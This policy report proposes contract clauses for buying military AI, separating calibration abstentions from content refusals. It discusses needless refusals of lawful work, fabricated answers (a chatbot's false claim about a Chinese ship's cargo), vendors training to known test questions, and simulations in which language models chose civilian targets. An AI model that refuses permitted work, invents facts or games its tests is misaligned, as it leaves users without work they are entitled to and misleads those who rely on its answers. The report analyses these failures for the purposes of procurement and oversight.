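The clauses below are this report's own proposal, and their numbers are examples. Neither GSA nor the Department has adopted the clauses, and a contracts lawyer would have to adapt them.

Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* recommends that GSA put a small set of fixed terms in the main contract and requirements for particular uses in each order. With the clauses laid out this way, a military buyer's main contract would contain the definitions, testing rights and order of precedence, and each order would add the tasks and their error limits.

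The definitions come first, because a promise of "minimal refusal rates" is dangerous when nobody has defined a refusal:

> "Abstention" means that the model declines to answer, wholly or partly, because information it needs is missing, contradictory or too uncertain. "Refusal" means that the model declines because of the user's purpose, the subject or the Vendor's policy. A reply that corrects a false premise is neither an abstention nor a refusal.

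The specification then describes what the model has to do:

> For each task in Schedule A, the model shall answer from the supplied sources where they contain the answer. Where they do not, it shall identify the missing fact. It shall point out a false premise and answer the corrected question if it can. Its stated confidence shall match how often it is right, within the limits in Schedule A.

For the task of ranking fuel depots from field reports, Schedule A might contain:

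| Measure | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, when the reports lack the answer | Below 1 percent |
| Abstentions, when the reports contain the answer | Below 5 percent |
| Right answers among those given with 90 percent confidence | At least 85 percent |
| Mistaken challenges to true premises | Below 2 percent |

The limits have to apply together, because a vendor held only to the first could pass by delivering a model that always abstains. The office that will rely on the answers should set the numbers, since it knows the consequences of a mistake.

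> The Government shall test the model as deployed, with the instructions and filters that users will have. It shall disclose the scoring rules and sample questions in advance but may keep the test questions secret. Payment for a Schedule A task falls due when the model passes.

The Business Software Alliance objected to secret government benchmarks because vendors can't build a product to a standard they haven't seen. That is a fair point about the standard, so the vendor should get the scoring rules. But if the vendor also gets the questions, it can train the model to answer those and little else. After a failed test, the government should show the vendor the questions the model got wrong so that the vendor can contest the grading. The government should then stop using those questions.

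The warranty extends the promise beyond the day of the test:

> The Vendor warrants that every version in use will meet the Schedule A limits when the Government tests it on fresh questions of the same kind. The Vendor does not warrant any individual answer.

A probabilistic system can still come with a guarantee about how often it fails. A manufacturer can't promise that a particular artillery shell will explode, but it can promise that no more than one in a hundred will be a dud. A vendor can make the same sort of promise about how often its system invents facts, provided that the test questions resemble the work. The warranty should exclude failures that the Department causes, for instance by rewriting the standing instructions or supplying an out-of-date list of enemy units.

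When a version fails, the vendor should first restore the last version that passed, within a day if possible. It should then have a fixed time, perhaps 15 days, to fix the new version, and receive a lower fee until it does. GSA's main remedy is to suspend use, which a civilian office can often tolerate, but a headquarters in the middle of an operation would usually prefer an older version to none.

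> No new model version or change to instructions, filters or document search shall reach users performing Schedule A tasks until the model passes again. Until then, the Vendor shall keep the accepted version available. The Vendor may install an emergency security patch at once if it notifies the Government within 24 hours. The Government shall retest within seven days.

The exception for patches addresses another of the Alliance's complaints about the June revision, that a 30-day wait could leave government systems exposed to a known vulnerability. The Alliance also said that vendors update commercial AI services continuously and can't notify every contracting officer individually. The retest clause would require vendors to maintain a fixed version for the military, which costs money, and the Foundation for American Innovation warned that special federal versions would mean fewer suppliers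 and higher prices. Limiting the clause to Schedule A tasks keeps that cost down, since an office that uses the model to edit emails, for example, doesn't need a fixed version.

An integrator will object that it can't make a model developer accept any of this, and the law may prevent the Department from requiring the developer to accept it. According to the Alliance, once the Department publishes a list of clauses, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 stops the Secretary from requiring any clause not on that list in subcontracts for commercial products. The Department can instead hold the integrator responsible for the whole system. An integrator can't retrain someone else's model, but it can choose between models, test before it switches, and negotiate for longer access to the old version. Developers sometimes give enough notice for that. Zava reports that Anthropic gave its commercial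 customers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet.

### Content: a licence and a disclosed list

The licence covers permission, and a separate list, Schedule B, records every exception to it:

> The Government may use the model for any lawful purpose. The Vendor shall apply no content restriction except those in Schedule B.

For each restriction, Schedule B should give:

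- the requests that the model will decline, with examples on both sides of the line;
- where the restriction sits, in training, standing instructions or a filter;
- who can lift it, and how quickly;
- whether the vendor will lift it for particular users or missions.

The Department may insist that the list include nothing from the vendor's policy, and under Hegseth's memo it probably would. The list would still be useful, because an officer planning a mission needs to know about any refusals that remain in the model's weights.

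No vendor can make the list complete, since training produces refusals that the developer never intended. The contract therefore needs a rule for the ones that users discover later:

> The Vendor shall remove an unlisted content restriction within five days if it is in an instruction or filter. If it is in the model's weights, the Vendor shall offer another model or a lower fee. The Vendor shall retrain the model only if both parties agree, and the Government shall then repeat every Schedule A test.

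This keeps GSA's distinction between changing a system and changing its weights. It also removes the contradiction that EFF and its co-signatories noticed, because the vendor is no longer in breach for a refusal it has no duty to cure. Repeating the tests shows whether the retraining has damaged abstention.

The vendor should be able to revoke the licence in some circumstances. The Alliance pointed out that the word "irrevocable" might prevent a vendor from suspending access when a customer misuses its product. But the Department can't accept a suspension during an operation. A reasonable compromise would let the vendor end the licence for a serious breach, with enough notice for the Department to move to another model, say 180 days.

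### When a filter blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asked which term prevails when a vendor's safety stack blocks a use that the contract permits. The answer depends on what the parties promised in the contract, and it would have differed between versions of GSA's clause.

The government would have won under the March draft, because GSA's clause overrode any conflicting vendor policy and a vendor can switch off a filter without retraining the model. The vendor would have had the better argument under the June revision, which licensed only the model's commercially available functions. A filter that comes with the commercial product is arguably part of what the government licensed. The final text also takes precedence over vendors' terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but that only matters if the two documents conflict. If no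 clause promises that the model will help with a lawful request, a usage policy that forbids the request doesn't conflict with the contract.

OpenAI's agreement is harder, because it reportedly contains both promises, lawful use for the Department and full discretion over the filters for OpenAI. Unless an unpublished term ranks them, a court would have to decide whether the discretion is a means of delivering the service or a limit on the licence. The proposed clause settles the matter in advance:

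> Schedule A governs whether the evidence supports an answer. The licence and Schedule B govern which purposes the model will assist. Both prevail over the Vendor's usage policy, its online terms and any right it has to operate filters. A right to use the model for any lawful purpose does not include a right to an answer that the evidence does not support.

If a filter blocks a request to rank fuel depots for a strike, and Schedule B doesn't list strike planning, the licence prevails and the block is a defect. If the filter blocks the answer because it contains a grid reference found in none of the reports, Schedule A prevails and the block stands. The officer can still ask for the ranking without the invented coordinates.

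Ranking the clauses doesn't give the Department a way to unblock a request at three in the morning, so the contract should provide a switch for each category of content filter, or an on-call vendor engineer who must act within minutes. The switch should not control the filters that check facts and citations. Google is reportedly required to adjust its "safety settings and filters" on request, apparently with no exception for filters of that kind.

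Someone also has to decide whether the blocked use is lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists "who decides?" among the questions the Anthropic dispute left for Congress. Until Congress answers, the practical choice is to have a named military lawyer make the decision and record it in writing. The vendor can challenge the decision later but can't delay the mission. Many vendors will dislike this because the customer's own lawyer is hardly neutral. A vendor that can't accept this arrangement for a particular use should list that use in Schedule B before signing, so the Department can see it and buy elsewhere.

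### Disputes over which kind a behaviour is

Suppose a model won't estimate how many soldiers are in a barracks that may also house families. The vendor says the imagery is too poor, but the Department suspects the vendor disapproves of the strike. The contract can require both sides to run the tests described earlier. Here, they would ask again with a complete list of the building's occupants, then repeat the original question but give the purpose as an evacuation instead of a strike.

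> If the parties disagree about whether a behaviour is a calibration safeguard or a content restriction, within five days they shall test it with better evidence and with a different purpose. The behaviour stays in place during that time. If the Vendor cannot then identify evidence or a test score that would change it, the parties shall treat it as a content restriction.

Leaving the disputed behaviour in place favours the vendor, and five days is a long time in a war, but letting the Department remove it at once would be worse. The Department might switch off a real guard against fabrication, and nobody would notice until a false answer had done harm. In an emergency, the officer should be able to demand the model's best guess, labelled as a guess and with its confidence attached. A calibration safeguard can allow this because its purpose is to prevent misplaced confidence, and the label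 makes the uncertainty clear.

The vendor carries the burden of proof because it knows how it trained the model, and the deadline stops the vendor from keeping a disputed behaviour in place for months.

The parties can use the same rule for policies with mixed motives, such as a requirement that a qualified person check the model's answers before anyone acts on them. The requirement belongs in Schedule A if the vendor names an error rate at which the check becomes unnecessary, and in Schedule B if no error rate would be low enough. When one behaviour has two causes, the parties should divide it between the schedules.

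### A log that separates abstentions from refusals

Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to keep a record of the questions from government users that their models decline, as evidence in case of a later dispute. The buyer needs such a record more than the vendor does, and it should distinguish the reasons:

> The system shall record each abstention, refusal, deflection, blank reply and correction of a premise separately, with the model version and any filter that acted. The Government shall own the log and give the Vendor monthly totals.

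The system shouldn't rely on the model's account of why it declined. GSA acknowledged a similar limit in its final clause. It requires AI agents to provide a summary of their recorded steps but warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A filter can reliably record its own actions, but trained reviewers should classify a monthly sample of everything else and rerun doubtful cases with better evidence.

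The government has to hold the log because the vendor may have no right to see requests on classified networks. Totals are enough for most purposes. If abstentions on one task fall from 12 percent to 2 percent after an update, and nobody has supplied better sources, the Department should retest the model for invented facts before treating the drop as an improvement. A rise in refusals after an update suggests that the vendor has added a restriction, which it should have disclosed under the notice term.

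### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's January memo calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. GSA's window for comparing a major new version with the old one lasts at least 30 days. An office that started testing on the day of release and used the whole window would have no time left to fix problems or install the model by the memo's deadline.

But GSA's window sets how long the government has access, and an office can finish testing sooner. The proposed clauses fit the deadline if the office prepares its questions in advance:

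| Days after release | Step |
|---|---|
| Before release | The office writes and checks fresh questions; the vendor gives early access if it can |
| 1 to 7 | Automated tests of the old and new versions, with identical settings |
| 8 to 14 | Experts grade longer work, such as summaries and plans |
| 15 to 21 | The vendor corrects failures, and the office retests with unused questions |
| 22 to 30 | The new model goes into use for each task it has passed |

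The last step makes the schedule realistic. A model that passes on maintenance manuals but fails on field reports can go to the mechanics on day 22, while the intelligence staff keep the old one. The Department would then be using the latest model for some tasks within 30 days. Three weeks is too short for a full military exercise, so any task that needs one, such as spotting enemy deception, will probably miss the deadline.

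If the new model fails every task, the clause and the memo conflict. The office can appeal to the memo's objectivity criterion, but that argument might not survive an impatient superior or the Barrier Removal Board. The contract can't prevent the Department from giving up a right that belongs to the Department. It can make the decision visible:

> The Government may waive a Schedule A test only in writing. The waiver shall name the official responsible, the task and the limits left untested. The Vendor's warranty continues to apply.

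The final sentence keeps the vendor from arguing that a customer who skipped the test accepted the defects. A vendor confident in its new model should have little objection to this, so resistance gives the official a reason to run the test after all.

### Making the remedies work in an Other Transaction agreement

GSA wrote its remedies for ordinary procurement contracts. Its cap on removal costs, for instance, applies after a termination "for cause", a term the procurement rules define. Other Transaction agreements fall outside those rules and the Contract Disputes Act, so a drafter who copied GSA's wording into one might get a right to terminate for cause with no definition of cause and no settled forum for disputes over it.

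Because the law doesn't supply these terms, the agreement has to define a failed Schedule A test as a default, name the official who declares the default, and give the vendor a deadline to respond. Disagreements about grading should go to an independent expert, and other disputes to two senior officials and then to a named forum. Following McDowell's suggestion, the agreement should also entitle the government to a specific sum when a version fails and the vendor doesn't correct it, so that a court is more likely to hear the claim. The vendor should have a matching claim if the government withholds payment after a version passes.

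Withholding payment is easier than recovering it. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was valued at $200 million, but the Department committed only about $2 million at signing. If the Department held back 20 percent of a $2 million payment until the model passed, it would keep $400,000. GSA's 25 percent cap, which applies only to the cost of removing the system, would be $500,000 on an order of that size. Both sums are small for a company with billions in revenue.

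The rest of the $200 million might give the vendor a commercial reason to fix an inaccurate model, even if no court ever hears the dispute. To create that incentive, the agreement should make a passed test a condition of each new order and include the Schedule A limits in the definition of a successful prototype, on which the larger production contract depends. This works only while the Department is willing to withhold the next order, and the Department loses that leverage if it has no other vendor or has built its operations around a single model.

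If production moves to an ordinary procurement contract, the drafter should copy both schedules and the order of precedence into it. Otherwise the new contract could restore the vendor's commercial terms and omit the accuracy limits.

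## How it goes wrong when the two kinds are treated as one

An order or contract that uses one word, such as "constraints" or "safety", for both kinds of safeguard can go wrong in at least five ways. The public evidence for these is uneven, and much of the case for them rests on inference.

| Failure | Sign a reviewer could look for | Public evidence from the US military |
|---|---|---|
| An order to remove "constraints" also removes warnings about uncertainty | Right answers and errors rise together, and errors rise faster | None; laboratory evidence only |
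| A vendor defends a moral limit as a reliability limit | The model still declines when the evidence is complete | One disputed case |
| A truthfulness requirement becomes a political test | Answers change after a complaint, though the sources have not | None; one related civilian case |
| Users who meet needless refusals ignore real warnings | Users demand an answer as often after an abstention as after a refusal | None; mixed civilian experiments |
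| Officials cut testing as red tape | The approval file contains only the vendor's own scores | Staff cuts are documented, but harm from them is inferred |

### Warnings removed along with limits

Suppose an office tells an integrator to remove every constraint from the tool that ranks fuel depots. The tool's standing instructions include "Do not discuss strike planning" and "Do not give a figure that no report contains". An engineer following the order could easily delete both lines. The officers would then get a ranking every time and would probably be pleased, though some rankings might rest on invented figures.

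A reviewer should look for a higher error rate among the answers rather than a higher total number of errors, because a model that declines less often will usually make more errors even if its judgement is as good as before. The harmless comparison questions described earlier can then show whether the model has stopped abstaining or is just answering harder questions.

No public account describes this happening in a military system. The evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, in which models became less accurate or started inventing facts after researchers weakened their refusals.

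### A moral limit defended as a reliability limit

Most of the harm from this failure comes later. The Department pays for trials, the model passes, and the vendor finds another reason to keep the limit. The next time that vendor warns that its model misreads a certain kind of radar image, officials may assume the warning is another moral objection presented as a technical one.

A reviewer can't test a limit that exists only in a contract by supplying the missing evidence and asking again, because there is no model's reply to check. The reviewer can only ask the vendor what score would be enough for it to lift the limit. Anthropic named no such score for its ban on fully autonomous weapons, but nobody has shown that its offer to work on reliability was insincere.

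### Truthfulness turned into a political test

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Suppose the Department's testers give a model the public record and ask who was responsible. An unnamed US official cited by Michigan Public (2026) said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted in September that the Trump administration had not directly accepted responsibility. A good answer would report both facts. But a tester who took "objectivity" to mean political balance might mark that answer down as hostile to the administration, and a vendor that wanted to pass would train its model to be vaguer.

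A reviewer can catch this by checking whether each test question has an answer key based on documents, and by reading complaints. If officials report answers for being unwelcome but can't point to a false statement in them, the requirement no longer protects accuracy.

The nearest real case is a civilian one from July 2025, when xAI's model Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Department signed its agreement with xAI the same month. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told DefenseScoop that xAI had caused Grok's behavior by updating the model's standing instructions "to nudge it towards a specific view". No government truthfulness rule was involved, but the episode shows that an instruction about viewpoint can do a lot of damage quickly.

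### Needless refusals and ignored warnings

Suppose a model declines 20 of an officer's requests in a week, 18 because of a policy on strike planning and two because the reports lack the fuel levels needed to answer. The officer learns that rewording a request often gets past the policy, so he or she rewords the other two as well, typing "just rank them", and the model invents the fuel levels. A usage log would show this as repeated, more insistent requests after the model abstained, with no new evidence attached.

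Research on alarms partly supports this. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had participants do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid monitored for system failures. Frequent false alarms hurt their performance more than frequent misses did, and made them less willing to act on the alarms.

Real workplaces may differ from the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied collision warnings at US control centres. Almost half the warnings were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers had begun to ignore the real ones. Controllers, though, can check each warning against the aircraft on their own screens. An officer must read all twelve field reports to check whether an abstention is justified, so the laboratory result seems the better guide here.

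Content restrictions can also hide facts that an officer needs. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, describes asking a model what happens when children are bombed at school, without euphemisms. The service produced a reply and immediately withdrew it for violating usage policies. This is one anecdote from a civilian product, but staff who assess civilian harm after a strike need that kind of description. A filter that removes it makes their assessment less accurate.

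### Testing cut as red tape

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46. The office oversees tests of major weapons and other systems under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself" and that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the Department had spent on its 2025 agreements with the four AI companies. She accepted that some research contracts might not need such testing and assessment.

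The cut to the testing office's staff is documented, but it is weak evidence that officials confused testing with usage limits. Hegseth justified it as removing redundant work, and it came more than seven months before the memo that ordered vendors' usage policies removed from contracts. It is unclear how much the office would have tested chatbots with its old staff. But the cut left fewer independent testers to object when the January memo listed testing among possible "blockers".

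For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for countries in conflict and chose what to attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose some civilian targets, which breaks the law-of-war rule that attackers must distinguish civilian from military targets. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an office that chose between them without testing could have picked the model with nearly four times as many.

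The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on, with the average civilian casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A short test would have missed the worst of this. These models are now old and the military runs its own versions, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Choosing a civilian target also isn't in itself a calibration failure, because a model may correctly identify a building as a hospital and still target it. But the same testers would look for both problems, so cutting their posts leaves fewer people to look for either.

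### The school at Minab

The Iran war is the largest known use of AI in US targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven included Claude. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

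O'Connor gives the death toll at Minab as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would mean the missile went where its operators aimed it. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report.

A school was on the target list because the United States had classified the building as a naval facility, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, but that tool wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The imagery they used was seven years old, according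 to the New York Times.

The model's role is much less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. It also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ because they define suggesting a target differently, and neither establishes that Claude suggested the school.

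Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had fed old data into Maven, according to Military Times. Other press reports, which O'Connor summarises, cite ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. An official told Egypt Independent's source that the failures went back years and involved several layers. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not released its conclusions by 26 November.

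The public record does not show that a model invented anything at Minab, or that anybody had removed a safeguard beforehand. Even a well-calibrated model would probably have repeated the database's description of a naval facility, and it could not have used a note in a tool it had no access to. But it might have had the date of the imagery, and a warning that the newest picture was seven years old could have made someone look again. No public account establishes whether Maven showed such a warning.

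The limits that Anthropic and the Department were fighting over that week would not have helped. People approved the strike, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover it, and the target was not an American under surveillance. A stricter or looser policy on either point would not have corrected the old database entry.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI can speed up this kind of error when it copies existing military tasks. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and therefore don't get them. A buyer could put one such feature in the specification by requiring a premise check that compares a target's recorded purpose with recent public maps.

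There is little evidence so far that AI targeting reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the military's early use of Maven in Somalia and found none. Early Maven analysed images and had no language model, so the finding has only limited relevance to Claude or its successors.

### The Chinese ship and GenAI.mil

The clearest reported case of an AI hallucination in military use occurred in 2026 and was reported by CNN that September. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the report, which looked like any other, before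 sending it up the chain of command.

Commanders believed the report. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at it more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

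CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment. If the sources are right, the model failed at calibration by presenting an unsupported conclusion as a finding, and the analyst then failed to check it before passing it on. The published accounts do not name the chatbot or mention any change to its safeguards, so the incident can't be blamed on an order to remove constraints, but such an order would make errors like this more likely. Refusing to discuss Chinese shipping would have prevented the error, but it would also have withheld every other answer on the subject, including the correct one.

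The incident can't be counted as a GenAI.mil error either, since the chatbot may have been a different product. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). But no error rate for the service appears to be public. The best-known complaint, about the hypothetical boat strike, concerned an answer that was largely right.

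At that scale even a low error rate matters. If each user asked ten questions a month and one answer in a thousand contained a serious fabrication, the service would produce 17,000 of them a month. Most would do no harm, but some would end up in documents that Congress relies on. A log of corrected answers would give a reviewer a better estimate than this guess.

### Do people check, and do warnings help?

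The analyst's mistake is called automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer without checking it properly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) reports a classic experiment in which students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer. Students also followed the computer's wrong advice in about two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and they had been told that the gauges were always right.

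In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI had a slight tendency to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. This matters for a service with 1.7 million users, many of whom are likely to know a little.

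Showing uncertainty helps somewhat. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A contract that asks only for "acknowledgement of uncertainty" could therefore get wording that most officers overlook.

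A confidence figure alone may not make decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more sensibly, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people need knowledge the AI lacks to correct its mistakes. By that reasoning, an analyst would need the original cargo manifest and time to read it.

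None of these experiments had serving officers assess real targets. Military training might make people more careful, while fatigue and deadlines might make them less so. Pfaff recommends systems that "make uncertainty visible" to commanders, but bases this on an argument about design, not a trial. The Department could run a trial cheaply by planting errors in an exercise and showing warnings to only half the staff.

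### The case for fewer refusals and more human review

Refusals can also lead to deaths. A model that won't discuss explosives is useless to an engineer trying to clear a mined road with casualties on the far side. No public case links a death to a refusal, but that is weak evidence that refusals are safe, because the military has little reason to publish such a case and the victim's unit might never connect the death to the refusal. Someone who thinks speed saves more lives than accuracy could fairly argue that press coverage is biased towards false answers because they make better stories than refusals.

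The same argument applies to abstention. The scoring rule used earlier gave an abstention 0 points, which assumes that waiting does no harm. If waiting loses *d* points, the model should answer when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than −*d*, which means when *p* is greater than (*c* − *d*) ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, raising *d* from 0 to 4 lowers the threshold from 90 percent to 50. A model that still required 90 percent confidence in an emergency would do harm, and an officer would be right to want the threshold lowered.

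Urgency justifies a lower threshold, but not false confidence. The engineer can use "probably the left verge, about 55 percent" and will move differently than if the model had sounded certain.

The other objection is that people catch the errors anyway, whatever the contract requires. The case of the Chinese ship partly supports this, because human review did stop the boarding, but only after the analyst and the commanders had all accepted the report. At Minab, several reviews failed to correct the database entry. People also make mistakes without AI, even when their equipment gives them accurate information. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

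Review also takes time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams sharing that work would have 72 minutes for each target, which might be plenty for a building with recent imagery and a clear history. The number of reviewers the military had and the number of targets it had vetted before the war are not public. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

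A calibration clause might add little in an office with enough reviewers and independent sources, but commanders can't assume they have such an office supporting them. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.
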